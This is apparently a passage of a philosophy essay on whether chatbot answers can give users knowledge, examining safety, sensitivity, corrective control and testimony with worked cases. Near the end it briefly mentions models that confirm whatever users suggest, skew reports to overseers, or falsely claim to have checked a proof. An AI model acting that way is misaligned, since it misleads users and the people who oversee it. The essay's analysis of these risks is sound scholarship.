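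Suppose a user asks a model for the year of the Treaty of Nerchinsk and gets 1689. A researcher then puts the same question to the same model 100 times, in the same words, and gets 1689 ninety-seven times and 1727 three times. We can treat each run as a close world in which the user pressed the key a moment earlier or later. As with the dice in the earlier example, we count every answer that she would have believed on the same basis, and not just the answer "1689":

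share of close worlds with a true answer = 97 ÷ 100 = 0.97

If an overwhelming majority means at least 95 per cent, the user's belief is weakly safe. It is not strongly safe, because in three of these worlds she believes that the year was 1727. It also fails the mixed version, because the runs differ from hers only in the random number the computer drew, and it is hard to think of closer worlds.

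The lottery seems to favour a stricter version of safety. If one chance in 14 million of having won is enough to deprive you of knowledge, three chances in 100 should be more than enough. But on the stricter version, no sampled answer would ever give anyone knowledge. At any temperature above zero, the sampling formula gives every token some probability, so there is always some chance of a wrong year, perhaps one in a billion. Many systems reduce that chance to exactly zero by discarding the least likely tokens before the draw. It would be odd if this gave users knowledge they would otherwise lack, since none of them could notice any change in the answers. I think a defender of safety has to tolerate some very small chances of error here, and then explain why the lottery is different.

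Strong safety also implies that we can know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. Peter Murphy, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, uses a version of the barn case due to Saul Kripke. All the facades in the district are red, and Mary is looking at a real barn that is blue. She could not easily have been wrong that it is a blue barn, since there are no blue facades, but she could easily have been wrong in believing that something is a barn. Strong safety therefore implies that she knows she is looking at a blue barn but doesn't know that she is looking at a barn. A chatbot could put its user in the same position. Suppose that a model often names the wrong journal, but never gives page numbers when it does so. A user who gets a journal and page numbers would know that the article appeared in that journal on those pages, but not that it appeared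 in that journal. We can avoid this result by saying that the user's basis for both beliefs is an answer with page numbers, but then what strong safety implies depends on how we describe the basis.

Repeated sampling is also limited as evidence of safety. A model with a one per cent chance of error on each run will still give 100 correct answers in a row about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a perfect score on 100 runs doesn't prove that an answer is strongly safe.

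### The same answer every time

An operator could try to remove the problem by lowering the temperature until the model outputs 1689 on all 100 runs of the user's question. If repeated runs were the only close worlds, the user's belief would then be strongly safe.

But she could also have worded the question differently. If there were ten natural wordings she might just as easily have typed, and eight always yielded 1689 while two ("When was the border treaty of Nerchinsk concluded?" and one other) always yielded 1727, she would have got a wrong answer in a fifth of the close worlds. That is too many even for weak safety. Fixing the sampling removes the luck in which answer the model generates for a given wording, but her answer still depends on which wording she happened to choose. Tests with reworded questions measure how often answers change in this way.

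We can't defend her belief as safe by saying that its basis was the model's answer to exactly the words she typed, even though that basis always gives the right year. The same defence would make the stopped clock a safe source, since it always shows the same time and would always be right if we held the moment of looking fixed. We still have to decide how much a question can differ from hers and still count, which is the generality problem again.

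The same fragility can occur outside chatbots. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026) discusses institutions such as banks, which may endorse a correct conclusion about a risk even though a small change in the data or choice of model would have falsely reassured them.

### One source or many?

Pritchard's conclusion is about "generative AI", as though this were a single source, but whether a belief is safe depends on its basis. Madison shows why in *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*, with an example adapted from Robert Nozick. A father sees his daughter and comes to know that she doesn't have a cold. He could easily have phoned his wife instead, and she would have told him the girl was well even if the girl had a cold, to spare him worry. A belief based on the phone call would have been unsafe, but he still knows that his daughter doesn't have a cold because he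 saw her.

Similarly, a user who asks a good model could easily have asked a worse one, and a user who asks about Nerchinsk could have asked about an obscure article. If the basis of her belief is "asking generative AI", an error by any system on any subject seems to count against that belief. But then "reading a newspaper" would be an unsafe basis too, because some newspapers print nonsense. Pritchard avoids this problem by describing his newspaper as a respected one and considering how it handles lottery results, but he doesn't narrow his description of models in the same way.

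This does not make his argument circular, because he groups the models together on the grounds that they all work by imitating human text. But even with a shared mechanism, how easily an error could have occurred can vary with the question and with the strength of the model.

The grouping is also hard to apply to current chatbots. When a chatbot uses a calculator to multiply two numbers, its answer is reliably right because of the calculator, not because it imitates text. Pritchard leaves open whether later kinds of AI could be trustworthy, but he doubts that "agentic" systems will be, because people usually describe them as extensions of generative AI. However, adding something to a source can make it safe, as the second parachute shows.

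### Do models take back their errors?

Pritchard supports the charge of indifference with the claim that a model usually retracts a false statement as soon as a user tells it that it has made a mistake. He takes this to show that the model was neither confused, since it gives way so readily, nor trying to deceive, since a deceiver would stick to the story. He concludes that the model never treated accuracy as necessary for a good answer.

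He cites no measurements of how often models do this. And even if they always retracted their errors, it would matter what they did when a user challenged a true answer. Suppose that two models each give 90 true answers and 10 false ones, and that a user replies "that's wrong" to all 100. Model A withdraws 8 of the false answers and 9 of the true ones. Model B withdraws 8 of the false answers and 72 of the true ones. The answers that they stand by are then true at these rates:

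Model A: 81 ÷ (81 + 2) ≈ 97.6%

Model B: 18 ÷ (18 + 2) = 90%

Model B retracts any answer when challenged, as we would expect of a source indifferent to the truth. Model A retracts mainly its false answers, so a user can learn something by challenging it. Someone who challenged only false answers would see the same behaviour from both. The readiness to retract errors that Pritchard describes is therefore compatible with both indifference to the truth and concern for it. People who misremember a date often concede immediately too, and we don't conclude that they never cared about getting it right.

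### From indifference to easy error

The idea that models are indifferent to truth is common, and Pritchard borrows the phrase "epistemic indifference" from Johan Fredrikzon. Slater, in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, describes chatbots as bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because they produce content without regard for its truth. Pritchard (2026) takes up the same charge in *AI and Bullshit*. By contrast, Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes evaluating models by the quality of their outputs instead of using Frankfurt's account.

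Even if models are indifferent to truth, it doesn't follow that their answers could easily be false. Pritchard himself compares a model to a thermometer when he argues that we couldn't trust it in the way we trust a person. A thermometer is indifferent to truth, but a good one could not easily be wrong about the temperature, because its liquid expands and contracts with the temperature. A conscientious witness may care about the truth and still could easily have been wrong because the light was bad.

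Pritchard's argument therefore also needs the claim that nothing else prevents a model's answers from easily being false. He grants that training makes an accurate answer the default, but thinks that models will also easily produce false answers, and in surprising ways. His evidence is that models invent facts and even sources, and that a model can describe one image well and another wildly wrongly when the two look identical to us. The work he cites on images, by Su and colleagues, dates from 2019, before the generative systems that people now use. The invented facts and sources are more relevant, but they are evidence only about the questions on which they occur. A model asked for a well-documented date may favour the right answer so strongly that neither sampling again nor rewording the question would change it, whereas almost any change might alter its answer about an obscure article.

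So I think Pritchard is right about many answers, but his premise doesn't show that all of them are unsafe. He could reply that the user cannot tell the safe answers from the unsafe ones. That is a serious but different problem, similar to Henry's among the barn facades.

### What an independent check adds

Pritchard advises users to be alert to hallucinations and ready to check what they read. Their beliefs can then have a safe basis, even though the model is not a safe source on its own. The check works like the second parachute. If a model is wrong 3 times in 100 and a check misses one error in 50, an error gets past the check only 6 times in 10,000 (0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006).

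This calculation assumes that the check catches the model's errors at least as well as it catches others, which may not hold for a second chatbot that learned from the same web page. Being alert is not always enough either. A careful reader may notice that an argument contradicts itself, but she cannot tell from the number 1727 alone that it is the wrong year for Nerchinsk. A check makes her belief safe only if it would have exposed a wrong answer.

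### When someone else would have corrected the mistake

Sometimes the safeguard comes from someone other than the user. Sanford Goldberg gives an example, which Madison retells. Frank pours away his leftover milk every morning but keeps the empty carton in the fridge until noon. One day he forgets to empty it. His sister Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. This is true, but on any other morning it would have been false. But Frank overhears her, and would have corrected her at once if he had emptied the carton. Goldberg concludes that Mary's statement is unsafe but that Sonny's belief is safe, because he could not easily have ended up believing a falsehood.

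Jennifer Lackey replies that Sonny's belief is unsafe when he first forms it, because he has only Mary's word. If Frank's silence makes it safe a few seconds later, it no longer rests on Mary's testimony alone. Madison agrees that the case fails, but argues that whatever makes Sonny's belief safe also makes Mary's statement safe, because Frank is listening while she speaks and would have corrected a false statement.

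A pharmacy's chatbot could work in the same way. Suppose that a pharmacist reads every answer and blocks the wrong ones before customers see them. A customer who thinks she is trusting only a model believes its answer about how many tablets to take. If Madison is right that a third party's monitoring can be part of a belief's basis, then the pharmacist's checking is part of the basis of her belief, and she may well know how many to take. Lackey's point about timing suggests that if the pharmacist reads the answers only after the customer does, the customer's belief is unsafe until the time for a correction has passed.

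In Goldberg's second case, Ralph reports his baseball team's wins confidently because he has read about them in the newspaper. When the team loses, he refuses to accept it and says they won, but less confidently. Joan knows this and believes him only when he sounds confident. A user who has learned that a model words its guesses differently from its well-supported answers would be in Joan's position. Madison replies that Joan relies on more than Ralph's word, since she also uses his tone and her knowledge of what it means. And when Ralph is reporting what a carefully edited newspaper printed, his statement could not easily have been false.

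Charlie Pelling tries to improve on these cases. In his example, Farmer Fred hears a rustle and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land." The rustle could easily have come from an animal, but it came from Randy. Fred's land extends further than his voice carries, so anyone who hears the shout is trespassing. Randy's belief therefore seems safe, although Fred's statement was not. A comparable chatbot case would be a museum chatbot that tells every visitor "you are in the east wing" and works only on the east wing's wireless network. Madison answers that Randy's belief is safe only if we count the two men's positions and the loudness of the shout as part of its basis, and those are not testimony.

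Madison concludes that nobody can get a safe belief solely from unsafe testimony. But if a belief counts as testimonial only when everything that supports it is testimony, there may be no purely testimonial knowledge, because what makes a statement safe always includes facts about the surroundings. Madison therefore recommends a looser definition. The choice of definition also affects Pritchard's conclusion, because "trusting a model alone" may describe either what the user has in mind or everything that in fact supports her belief. Only the second sense rules out a safeguard that she doesn't know about.

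### Knowledge without safety

Other philosophers reject the requirement itself. Stephen Hetherington has argued since the 1990s that knowledge can be lucky, even in Gettier cases. On a view like this, the user who got 1689 from a weak model may know the date, although she came close to not knowing it. Most epistemologists find this hard to accept. The view makes it difficult to say what is wrong with relying on a stopped clock, except that it is a bad habit.

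Guindon argues against the safety requirement but keeps the idea that knowledge excludes luck. Guindon points out that the usual defence of the requirement is circular. Philosophers say that knowledge must be safe because Henry doesn't know that he sees a barn, and that Henry doesn't know because his belief could easily have been false. To avoid this circularity, Guindon looks at other achievements that luck is supposed to exclude.

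Doing the right thing for the right reasons is an achievement that seems to tolerate luck. Danny runs into a smoke-filled house and rescues her dog. The elderly couple next door are normally at home, but today they are at a church bazaar. If they had stayed in, Danny would still have saved the dog first, which would have been wrong. She could easily have acted wrongly, but she still seems to deserve credit. Guindon makes a similar case about justified belief and argues that if knowledge is the same kind of achievement, we should expect it to tolerate the same kind of luck.

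There is also a direct counterexample. Efe plans to paint her gallery's red walls white and light them with red spotlights for Fahim's birthday party. The shop sells her blue paint by mistake, so she leaves the walls as they are and the spotlights off. Fahim arrives, sees the red walls and believes that they are red. If the shop had sold her white paint, he would have seen white walls under red light and falsely believed that they were red. Guindon finds it obvious that Fahim knows the walls are red.

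We can construct a similar chatbot case. A company is about to install a faulty update that would make its model give wrong dates, but an engineer cancels it at the last minute. A user then asks about Nerchinsk and gets the right answer. It would be strange to say that she lacks knowledge because of an update that was never installed. If she does have knowledge, then at least strong safety is too strict.

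This doesn't help much with the model that answers 1727 three times in 100. Guindon notes that Fahim's case may differ from Henry's because the facades actually exist in Henry's district, while the white paint exists only in other possible worlds. Like the facades, the model's tendency to produce 1727 actually exists. Giving up safety also doesn't automatically turn trust in a chatbot into knowledge. Guindon still requires a person's belief to be true because of her own abilities, and a user who believes whatever she reads has contributed very little to getting the date right.

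### Answers that could not have been false

Mathematical beliefs raise a different problem for safety. Zhao (2021), in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, discusses an example of Pritchard's in which Mathema multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that produces random numbers, and gets 156. Since 12 × 13 = 156 is true in every possible world, Mathema doesn't believe it falsely in any close world. His belief therefore passes the original test for safety even though it is true by pure luck.

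The usual remedy, which we also used for the treaty date, is to count other beliefs he might have formed. Pritchard counts every belief formed on the same basis, so the 157 that the calculator might have shown counts against the 156 it did show. Timothy Williamson's version also covers similar beliefs formed on similar bases. Others count only beliefs that answer the same question.

Counting only answers to the same question would not be enough for chatbots. Suppose that someone asks a model whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, and it correctly answers yes on every run and for every wording. But it also answers yes for every other number of this form, including 2⁶⁷ − 1, which equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Resampling or rewording the question would not reveal the problem, because the answer is true every time. We also have to count the model's answers about other numbers, and decide which numbers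 to include.

If we count too much, on the other hand, we lose knowledge that people seem to have. In a case by Sven Bernecker, Mia asks a customer in a football bar about a match and learns that it was a draw. The regulars always know who won, but they are often wrong about scores. The customer could easily have told her a wrong score instead, but she still seems to know that the match was a draw. A defender of safety can say that the score answers a different question, but the example of the primes shows that other questions sometimes matter.

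Zhao uses two cases to argue that no way of drawing the line will work. In the first, which comes from José Zalabardo, Roger's friend Novak works for the British intelligence service MI6 and is a reliable informant about it on every topic but one. Novak wrongly believes that MI6 keeps living brains in vats, and to hide this he tells Roger that it doesn't. Roger believes him, and the belief is true only because Novak's lie cancels out his mistake. In the second, which Zhao adapts from Lackey, a teacher called Stella rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from good sources. Her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge from her lessons.

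Neither Roger nor the pupils could easily have gone wrong about the subject itself. The only false belief they could easily have formed is that the speaker, Novak for Roger and Stella for the pupils, believes what they say. If that belief counts against safety, both Roger's and the pupils' beliefs about the subject are unsafe, which is the right verdict only for Roger; if it doesn't count, both are safe, which is right only for the pupils. Zhao concludes that widening safety to cover other propositions cannot give the right verdict on both cases.

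The dilemma carries over to a model that gives a correct theorem and would, if asked, falsely say that it had checked the proof. Zhao's cases suggest that safety alone can't settle whether that nearby falsehood about the model's work should count against the reader's belief in the theorem. One solution is to require also that the belief be true because of someone's ability, as Pritchard's own theory of knowledge does. Roger's belief is true because a lie misfired, while the pupils' belief is true because Stella prepared her lessons well. This solution seems promising to me, but it means that safety by itself doesn't exclude all harmful luck. For mathematical answers, the reader does better to look at what supports the theorem. If a computer has checked every step of the proof, her belief need not depend on what the model says.

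### Good sources among lookalikes

Even a stable answer may come from a good source surrounded by bad ones that look the same. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, describes a modern version of Henry's case. Derek, a radiologist, examines a patient's lung scan and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour. Unknown to him, a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. Derek's eyesight and training are good, and the scan he examines is genuine. But he could easily have opened another file and formed a false belief, so Matthews concludes that Derek doesn't know that this scan is free of tumours.

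The case is more realistic than one about papier-mâché barns. Matthews reports a 2019 experiment by Mirsky and colleagues in which radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90 per cent of the time. Even after being told about the fakes, the radiologists got 60 per cent of those scans wrong. Matthews hopes that realistic cases will produce more agreement than Henry's does. Guindon cites a study of cases like Henry's that found older people less willing than younger people to say that Henry knows. Only a similar survey could show whether the scans would produce more agreement.

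Matthews then supposes that the hacker has altered only one scan. He thinks that if the district had only one facade, Henry would know that he sees a barn, because the world would differ so much from the original that the risk would hardly matter. But a single deepfake makes Derek's situation more like ours, where convincing fakes exist but are rare. Matthews infers that, on Pritchard's account, the danger remains close and we therefore can't gain knowledge from online videos in general. He takes this as a reason to look for a different account.

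This comparison seems mistaken to me, because whether Derek could easily have opened the fake depends on his own batch and how he picks files from it, not on how much his hospital resembles ours. If there is one fake among fifty scans and one facade among fifty buildings, Derek and Henry are in equally good positions. On the strong reading, both lack knowledge if they could easily have met the fake. On the weak reading, both have it, since they would have been right in 98 per cent of cases. John Greco, whose theory Matthews considers as an alternative, accepts a weak version, which requires only that a person's ability almost always succeed in the relevant environment. Scepticism about all online video therefore depends on the strong reading, which would also rule out every sampled answer from a chatbot.

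Chatbots can leave their users in Henry's position too. Suppose an app store lists ten history assistants that write equally well, but only one gets obscure dates right. A user happens to install that one, and it gives her the same correct year however she words the question. If she had tapped the icon beside it, she would have got a wrong year. Her luck is as harmless as the bank teller's if she would have noticed the other assistant's error. If she would have believed it just as readily, she is like Henry, and making her own assistant more accurate would not help. She would need some way to tell the accurate assistant from the other nine, such as published test results for each on obscure dates.

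## Arguments from sensitivity: would the model have said so anyway

Sensitivity concerns situations in which the belief is false, even remote ones, whereas safety concerns situations close to the actual one. For a chatbot, the test is whether the model would have given the same answer if that answer had been wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the condition famous by building a theory of knowledge around it in 1981.

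### The tracking theory

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged version of the original chapter, starts from the idea that a true belief is knowledge when it varies with the facts. A person S knows that p if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. if p were false, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

A belief that meets the third condition (variation) and the fourth (adherence) "tracks" the truth. Nozick used "sensitivity" for both conditions together, but Becker and Black write in *The resilience of sensitivity* that the word now usually means variation alone.

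Variation excludes many Gettier cases. Suppose there are two people in your office, and you have strong evidence that the first owns a Ford. The first doesn't, but the second, a stranger, does. Your belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true, but you would still hold it if neither of them did. The condition also resolves Goldman's puzzle about barn facades in Sweden. Facades affect whether Henry knows he is seeing a barn only if one might have stood in front of him had the barn not been there. That is the case when facades fill his own district, but not when they are all abroad.

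Adherence requires more than that p is true and S believes it, because it also covers nearby situations in which p is still true. In an example by Gilbert Harman, newspapers report that a dictator has been killed, and then all the country's media falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick thinks he doesn't know it, because he would have given up his belief if he had heard the denials. A chatbot's user is in a similar position if she believes a correct answer but would have stopped believing it if she had typed "are you sure?", because the model would have retracted it.

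Both conditions need a reference to the method by which the person forms the belief. Nozick's reason is the case from which Madison adapted the father and daughter. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well, and so knows it, although her family would have told her he was well even if he were ill. Baumann, in *Nozick's defense of closure*, writes the revised conditions as follows, where M is the method and "A □→ B" means "if A were so, B would be so":

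variation: (not-p, and S uses M to settle whether p) □→ S does not believe p through M

adherence: (p, and S uses M to settle whether p) □→ S believes p through M

If the grandmother looked at her grandson when he was sick, she would not conclude that he was well. It no longer matters what she would believe if her family told her he was well.

### Settled facts, changing facts and live searches

Suppose the talks at Nerchinsk had lasted longer and Russia and China had signed the treaty in 1690. The documents would have given that date, historians would have copied it, and a model trained on their books would have answered "1690". The user would not have believed the year was 1689, so her actual belief meets the variation condition.

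The model's answer varies with the fact only because the training text does. Lopez-Paz (2026) points out in *Against All Likelihood* that enough repetition in that text can make a falsehood probable. Repetition can also make a true answer insensitive. If a king really did speak the last words that every biography attributes to him, but his admirers would have invented the same words had he died in silence, then a model would have quoted them either way.

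Facts that can change after training ends raise a different problem. Suppose a model's training text ends in March and names Marco Ruiz as the director of a museum. In June the museum's board considers replacing him and keeps him by one vote. In September a user asks the model, which has no web access, who runs the museum. It names Ruiz, and she believes it. Her belief is true by luck. Nothing that happened after March could affect the model's answer, so it would still have named Ruiz if one board member had voted differently and the board had replaced him.

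Asking again would not reveal the problem, since the model might name Ruiz every time, however the question is worded. Lopez-Paz draws on Nozick's later book on invariance and proposes judging a statement by whether it stays the same across relevant changes in the environment. This could expose an answer that depends on the question's wording. But an outdated answer also stays the same when the question is reworded, and it is wrong because it did not change when the facts did.

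Now suppose the chatbot can search the web, and it takes the director's name from the museum's staff page. Two things must hold for the answer to be sensitive:

Ruiz is replaced □→ the page names his successor

(Ruiz is replaced, and the page names his successor) □→ the answer names his successor

The first condition holds if the museum updates the page on the day of any change. It fails if nobody has edited the page for two years, and the user is then right by luck even though the model read the page correctly. The second condition fails if the model runs a search but then repeats the name it learned in training. Giving the model an altered page with a different name would test the second condition, but not how well the museum maintains its website.

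*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes other ways retrieval can fail while appearing to work. The search index may hold an old copy of the page. The software may cut a document in the wrong place and pass on half a record, or it may pick a passage worded like the question but about something else. A link beneath the answer therefore doesn't show that the answer would have been different if the facts had been different.

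### Where safety and sensitivity disagree

When the model has no web access, the user's belief about the museum fails both the sensitivity and safety conditions. It is unsafe because Ruiz kept his job by one vote, so she could easily have formed a false belief.

Safety and sensitivity give different results in another case. Suppose she asks the same model whether a sound, well-maintained bridge is still standing, and it says yes. The bridge could not easily have collapsed since March, so her belief is safe. But if it had collapsed in August, the model would still have said yes, so her belief is insensitive. Most people would probably say that she knows the bridge is standing, which favours safety over sensitivity.

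However, as with the treaty date picked by dice, the belief is safe because of the fact, not its source. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, calls such beliefs vacuously safe and notes that they would be safe even if they came from an astrologer. The model's answer differs from an astrologer's because it depended on the facts until March. If the bridge had collapsed before then, the training text would probably have mentioned it.

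A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe. The weak model described earlier gives 60 per cent to 1689 and 40 per cent to 1727. If the treaty had dated from 1690, the model would have learned to favour 1690 instead, and its user would not have believed that the year was 1689. Her belief therefore meets the variation condition, even though she had a 40 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer.

Adherence catches this kind of luck, because the model often fails to answer 1689 even though that is correct. But Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, thinks there is compelling reason to deny that adherence matters, and Steven Luper, as summarised by Becker and Black, holds that a method can give knowledge even if it sometimes misses a truth. Chatbots support Luper's point. A model that answers "1689" on six runs in ten and "I am not sure" on the other four violates adherence just as badly as one that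 answers "1727" on those four, but only the second gives its user a false belief. Safety handles both models better, since variation alone overlooks luck in the sampling and adherence penalises a model for admitting uncertainty.

### Knowledge of what usually happens

The bridge is one of a family of counterexamples about inductive knowledge, meaning knowledge based on what has happened before. *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* (Zhao, 2025) discusses another, introduced by Ernest Sosa. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that has never failed, and a few moments later believes that the bag is in the basement. He seems to know this, but he would still have believed it was there if it had got stuck on the way down.

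Troy Cross and others reply that if the bag were not in the basement, this would more likely be because the chute was closed for maintenance or Ernie was busy than because the bag got stuck. They argue that Ernie would then not have believed it was there. Zhao answers that Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down, so situations in which he never drops it are irrelevant. Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is very likely in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible, since we ordinarily say we know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will.

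Becker and Roush's reply is more useful for chatbots than for Ernie. The model could have answered "Ruiz was the director in March, and directors usually stay for several years." The first half is sensitive in the same way as the treaty date, and the user can learn from the second half what kind of evidence she has about September. If the answer includes the date of its information, she can form a sensitive belief about March without assuming nothing has changed since.

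### Which method did she use?

Zhao's own argument is that neither place for the reference to the method gets every case right. Baumann's formula puts it in the "if" part, so we imagine Ernie using the same method in a world where the bag isn't in the basement, and he doesn't count as knowing. Some philosophers put it only in the second part, and ask whether he would still believe the falsehood through that method. If the bag weren't in the basement, Ernie might never have dropped it, so this version can count him as knowing. But it also counts a grandmother as knowing that her grandson is well when her eyesight is too poor to tell whether he is sick or healthy. If he were ill, her family would keep him away and reassure her, so she would not form a false belief by looking.

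The museum's user could resemble this grandmother. Suppose Ruiz's dismissal would have been front-page news, so the user would have read about it and never asked the model. Her belief is then sensitive on the second version, even though the model would have named Ruiz whatever the board decided. The first version assesses the model better because under it she still asks the model. If she also reasons that she would have heard about a dismissal, her belief has a different and better basis.

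We must also say how finely to divide methods, which is the generality problem again. Nozick counted two methods as the same if they seem the same "from the inside". But a chatbot may answer one question from a live page and another from its training, and the two answers may look identical on the screen. Sanford Goldberg, according to Becker and Black, argues that the method behind a testimonial belief should include the particular speaker and how that speaker formed the belief. For a chatbot, the method would then include the particular model and whether it searched. Baumann warns that Nozick's defenders can describe a method so that the person knows, while his critics can describe it so that she doesn't, and nothing settles which description is right. The problem is a little easier with software, because a log can record whether a search took place and what it returned.

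### Knowing one thing but not what follows from it

The most famous objection to the tracking theory is that it violates closure, the principle that if you know something and correctly deduce something else from it, you know that too. Nozick rejected closure. He believed that he was awake and sitting in Jerusalem. If he had not been, he might have been lying down or in a nearby town, and he would not have believed that he was sitting in Jerusalem. So on his theory, he knew it. From this he could deduce that he was not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while someone stimulated his brain to produce that belief. But if he had been in the tank, he would still have believed that he wasn't, so on his theory he did not know that he wasn't in it.

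Most philosophers would rather reject Nozick's theory than give up closure. The objection also arises in less exotic cases. Baumann mentions a thermometer that is reliable only between 0 and 100 degrees Celsius. If it reads 37, then on Nozick's theory you can know that the temperature is 37 degrees but not that it is above minus 40, because the thermometer might give a false reading at temperatures that low.

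Suppose our user knows from an up-to-date staff page that Ruiz is the director, and infers that the page is not wrongly naming a former director. If the page were wrongly naming a former director, she would still believe that it wasn't. So, on Nozick's theory, she knows who the director is but not that the page is right about it. It would be odd for her to say this about herself, but Alspector-Kelly suggests that it sounds less odd about someone else. A woman reads on a posted timetable that her train leaves in half an hour, and goes to get coffee. Her husband then asks the ticket agent whether the timetable has changed recently, and learns that it hasn't. He could naturally say that his wife knows when the train leaves but doesn't know that the timetable hasn't changed.

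For chatbots, the failure of closure is partly an advantage, because it explains why a user cannot establish that a model is accurate by reasoning from the model's own answers, as Roxanne mistakenly tried to do with the fuel gauge. Defenders of closure instead explain this by saying that the user must already have good grounds for trusting the model before she can learn anything from its answer.

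Baumann argues that Nozick replaced closure with a narrower principle rather than just abandoning it. As Becker and Black summarise it, knowledge of p carries over to a consequence q only if the person's belief in p also tracks the truth of q. Our user can come to know from "Ruiz is the director" that Tom Adeyemi is not, because if Adeyemi were the director, the page would list him and she would not believe that it was Ruiz. She cannot come to know in this way that the page is up to date, because she would still believe that Ruiz was the director if the page were outdated. The principle seems to give the right result in both cases.

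Mathematical truths pose the same problem for sensitivity as for safety, because any belief in one automatically meets the variation condition. Topey suggests that when someone asks whether her own belief is true by luck, she should also consider impossible situations that she cannot rule out by reasoning alone. Under this proposal, the model that labels every number of the form 2ⁿ − 1 prime fails the test. A user who cannot check 2⁶¹ − 1 must allow that it might not be prime, and the model would have labelled it prime in that case too.

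### Inherited and live correction

We can use Nozick's conditions to check whether a belief varies with the facts, but not to find which parts of a system make it vary. Reynolds tries to explain this for an "arrangement", which is a model together with any documents, tools, sensors and human reviewers that can affect its output on a given task. An output is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can change what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

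Derivative answerability comes from people having measured things, checked records and corrected mistakes in the past. Some effects of those corrections survive in the training text and then in the model. Propaganda can shape a model as strongly as scientific measurements do, but it doesn't pass on this benefit, because its writers revised it to persuade rather than to be accurate. Live answerability requires that a new mismatch with the facts be able to affect the current output. Derivative answerability is enough for the date of a treaty, but not for the name of a museum's current director.

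Developers can strengthen derivative sensitivity by training a model against automatic checks, such as a program that tests its code or verifies its proofs. These checks correct the model's errors only during training. Reynolds notes that a model trained this way on arithmetic still cannot determine whether today's figure is right.

Reynolds uses "corrective control" for the ability to detect and repair new errors. Suppose that Adeyemi has replaced Ruiz, and the model is about to answer "Ruiz". Corrective control then has five conditions:

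- **Target access:** news of the change reaches the arrangement, for example through an updated staff page.
- **Detectability:** the arrangement can register that the page and the draft answer conflict.
- **Independence:** the page doesn't merely repeat the error, as a website that copied the museum's March staff list would.
- **Attribution:** the conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing, here the director's name.
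- **Effective uptake:** the answer improves in time to be of use.

All five conditions must hold along a single connected route. A separately calibrated monitor may correctly raise an alarm whenever a thermometer's readings drift, but the fifth condition fails if everyone ignores the alarm. Corrections can also be short-lived. A user who tells the model the new director's name may improve the rest of her conversation, but the next user will get the old name unless the system stores the correction.

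Reynolds calls this a study of "truth-tracking", but uses the term more modestly than Nozick did. Nozick meant a relation between one person's belief and one fact, which is supposed to amount to knowledge, while Reynolds means the pattern of support that helps an arrangement get things right across a range of tasks. A user can track the date of Nerchinsk in Nozick's sense through a model with no live connection to anything. An arrangement with excellent live connections may still give someone a lucky answer from the one page its index has failed to update.

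### Which additions should help

If different tasks need different connections to the facts, then adding one connection should improve some answers and leave others much as they were. Reynolds makes the following predictions:

| Addition | Where it should help | Where errors should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | Recent facts, quotations, author lists | Questions that need a measurement, an observation or an experiment |
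| Running code | Calculation and programming, especially if the model revises its work after a failed test | Cases where the test is a poor stand-in for the real goal |
| Self-consistency (sampling several answers and favouring the one they agree on) | Incoherent reasoning | Facts on which none of the samples has outside evidence |
| Images | Recognising objects | Precise measurement, and the effects of an action |
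| Training on human ratings | Suitability for conversation | Facts that the raters cannot check |

Self-consistency would not help the museum's user, since every sample would name Ruiz. Training on ratings can even make answers sensitive to approval instead of the facts. A model might, for example, confirm whatever date a user suggests for the treaty, and a model's reports to its overseers could go wrong in the same way.

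Reynolds proposes an experiment with two sets of medical questions. One set asks for recommendations written down in guidelines, and the answers to the other depend on a particular patient's current condition. Retrieval should help mainly with the first set and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If retrieval alone improved both equally, that would count against the theory. The accompanying simulations test only the method of analysis, so they are not evidence about real models. Even the predicted result would not be decisive, because it would also fit a simpler theory that models do better when they have relevant information. Reynolds accepts this, and says the theory must also do better than its rivals at predicting results for new combinations of tools and tasks, or at choosing which tool to add.

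Another proposed test compares two checkers, one from the same family as the model it checks and one trained separately. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The related checker accepts 60 of the wrong answers and rejects 40 right ones, while the separate checker accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects 80 right ones. Both judge 900 answers correctly, but the related checker lets through three times as many errors. Someone who relies on a checker to catch a model's mistakes therefore needs to know how often it accepts wrong answers, as well as how often it rejects right ones.

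## Thought experiments about speakers who lack knowledge

A quicker argument that chatbots cannot give their readers knowledge does not depend on error rates or close possible worlds. It starts from the idea that a speaker can give a hearer only knowledge that the speaker already has. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare this to asking a friend to pay your bar tab, which she can't do if she is as broke as you are. On this view, if language models know nothing, readers gain no knowledge by taking their word, however accurate the answers are.

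### The principle and the argument

This is the transmission view of testimony. Robert Audi, one of its best-known defenders, wrote that testimony "transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it". The principle behind it is counter-closure, which Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, an article in the journal *Social Epistemology*, states in a strict form. With H for the hearer and S for the speaker, it amounts to this:

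Necessarily, if H believes p solely because S testified that p, and H knows p, then S knows p.

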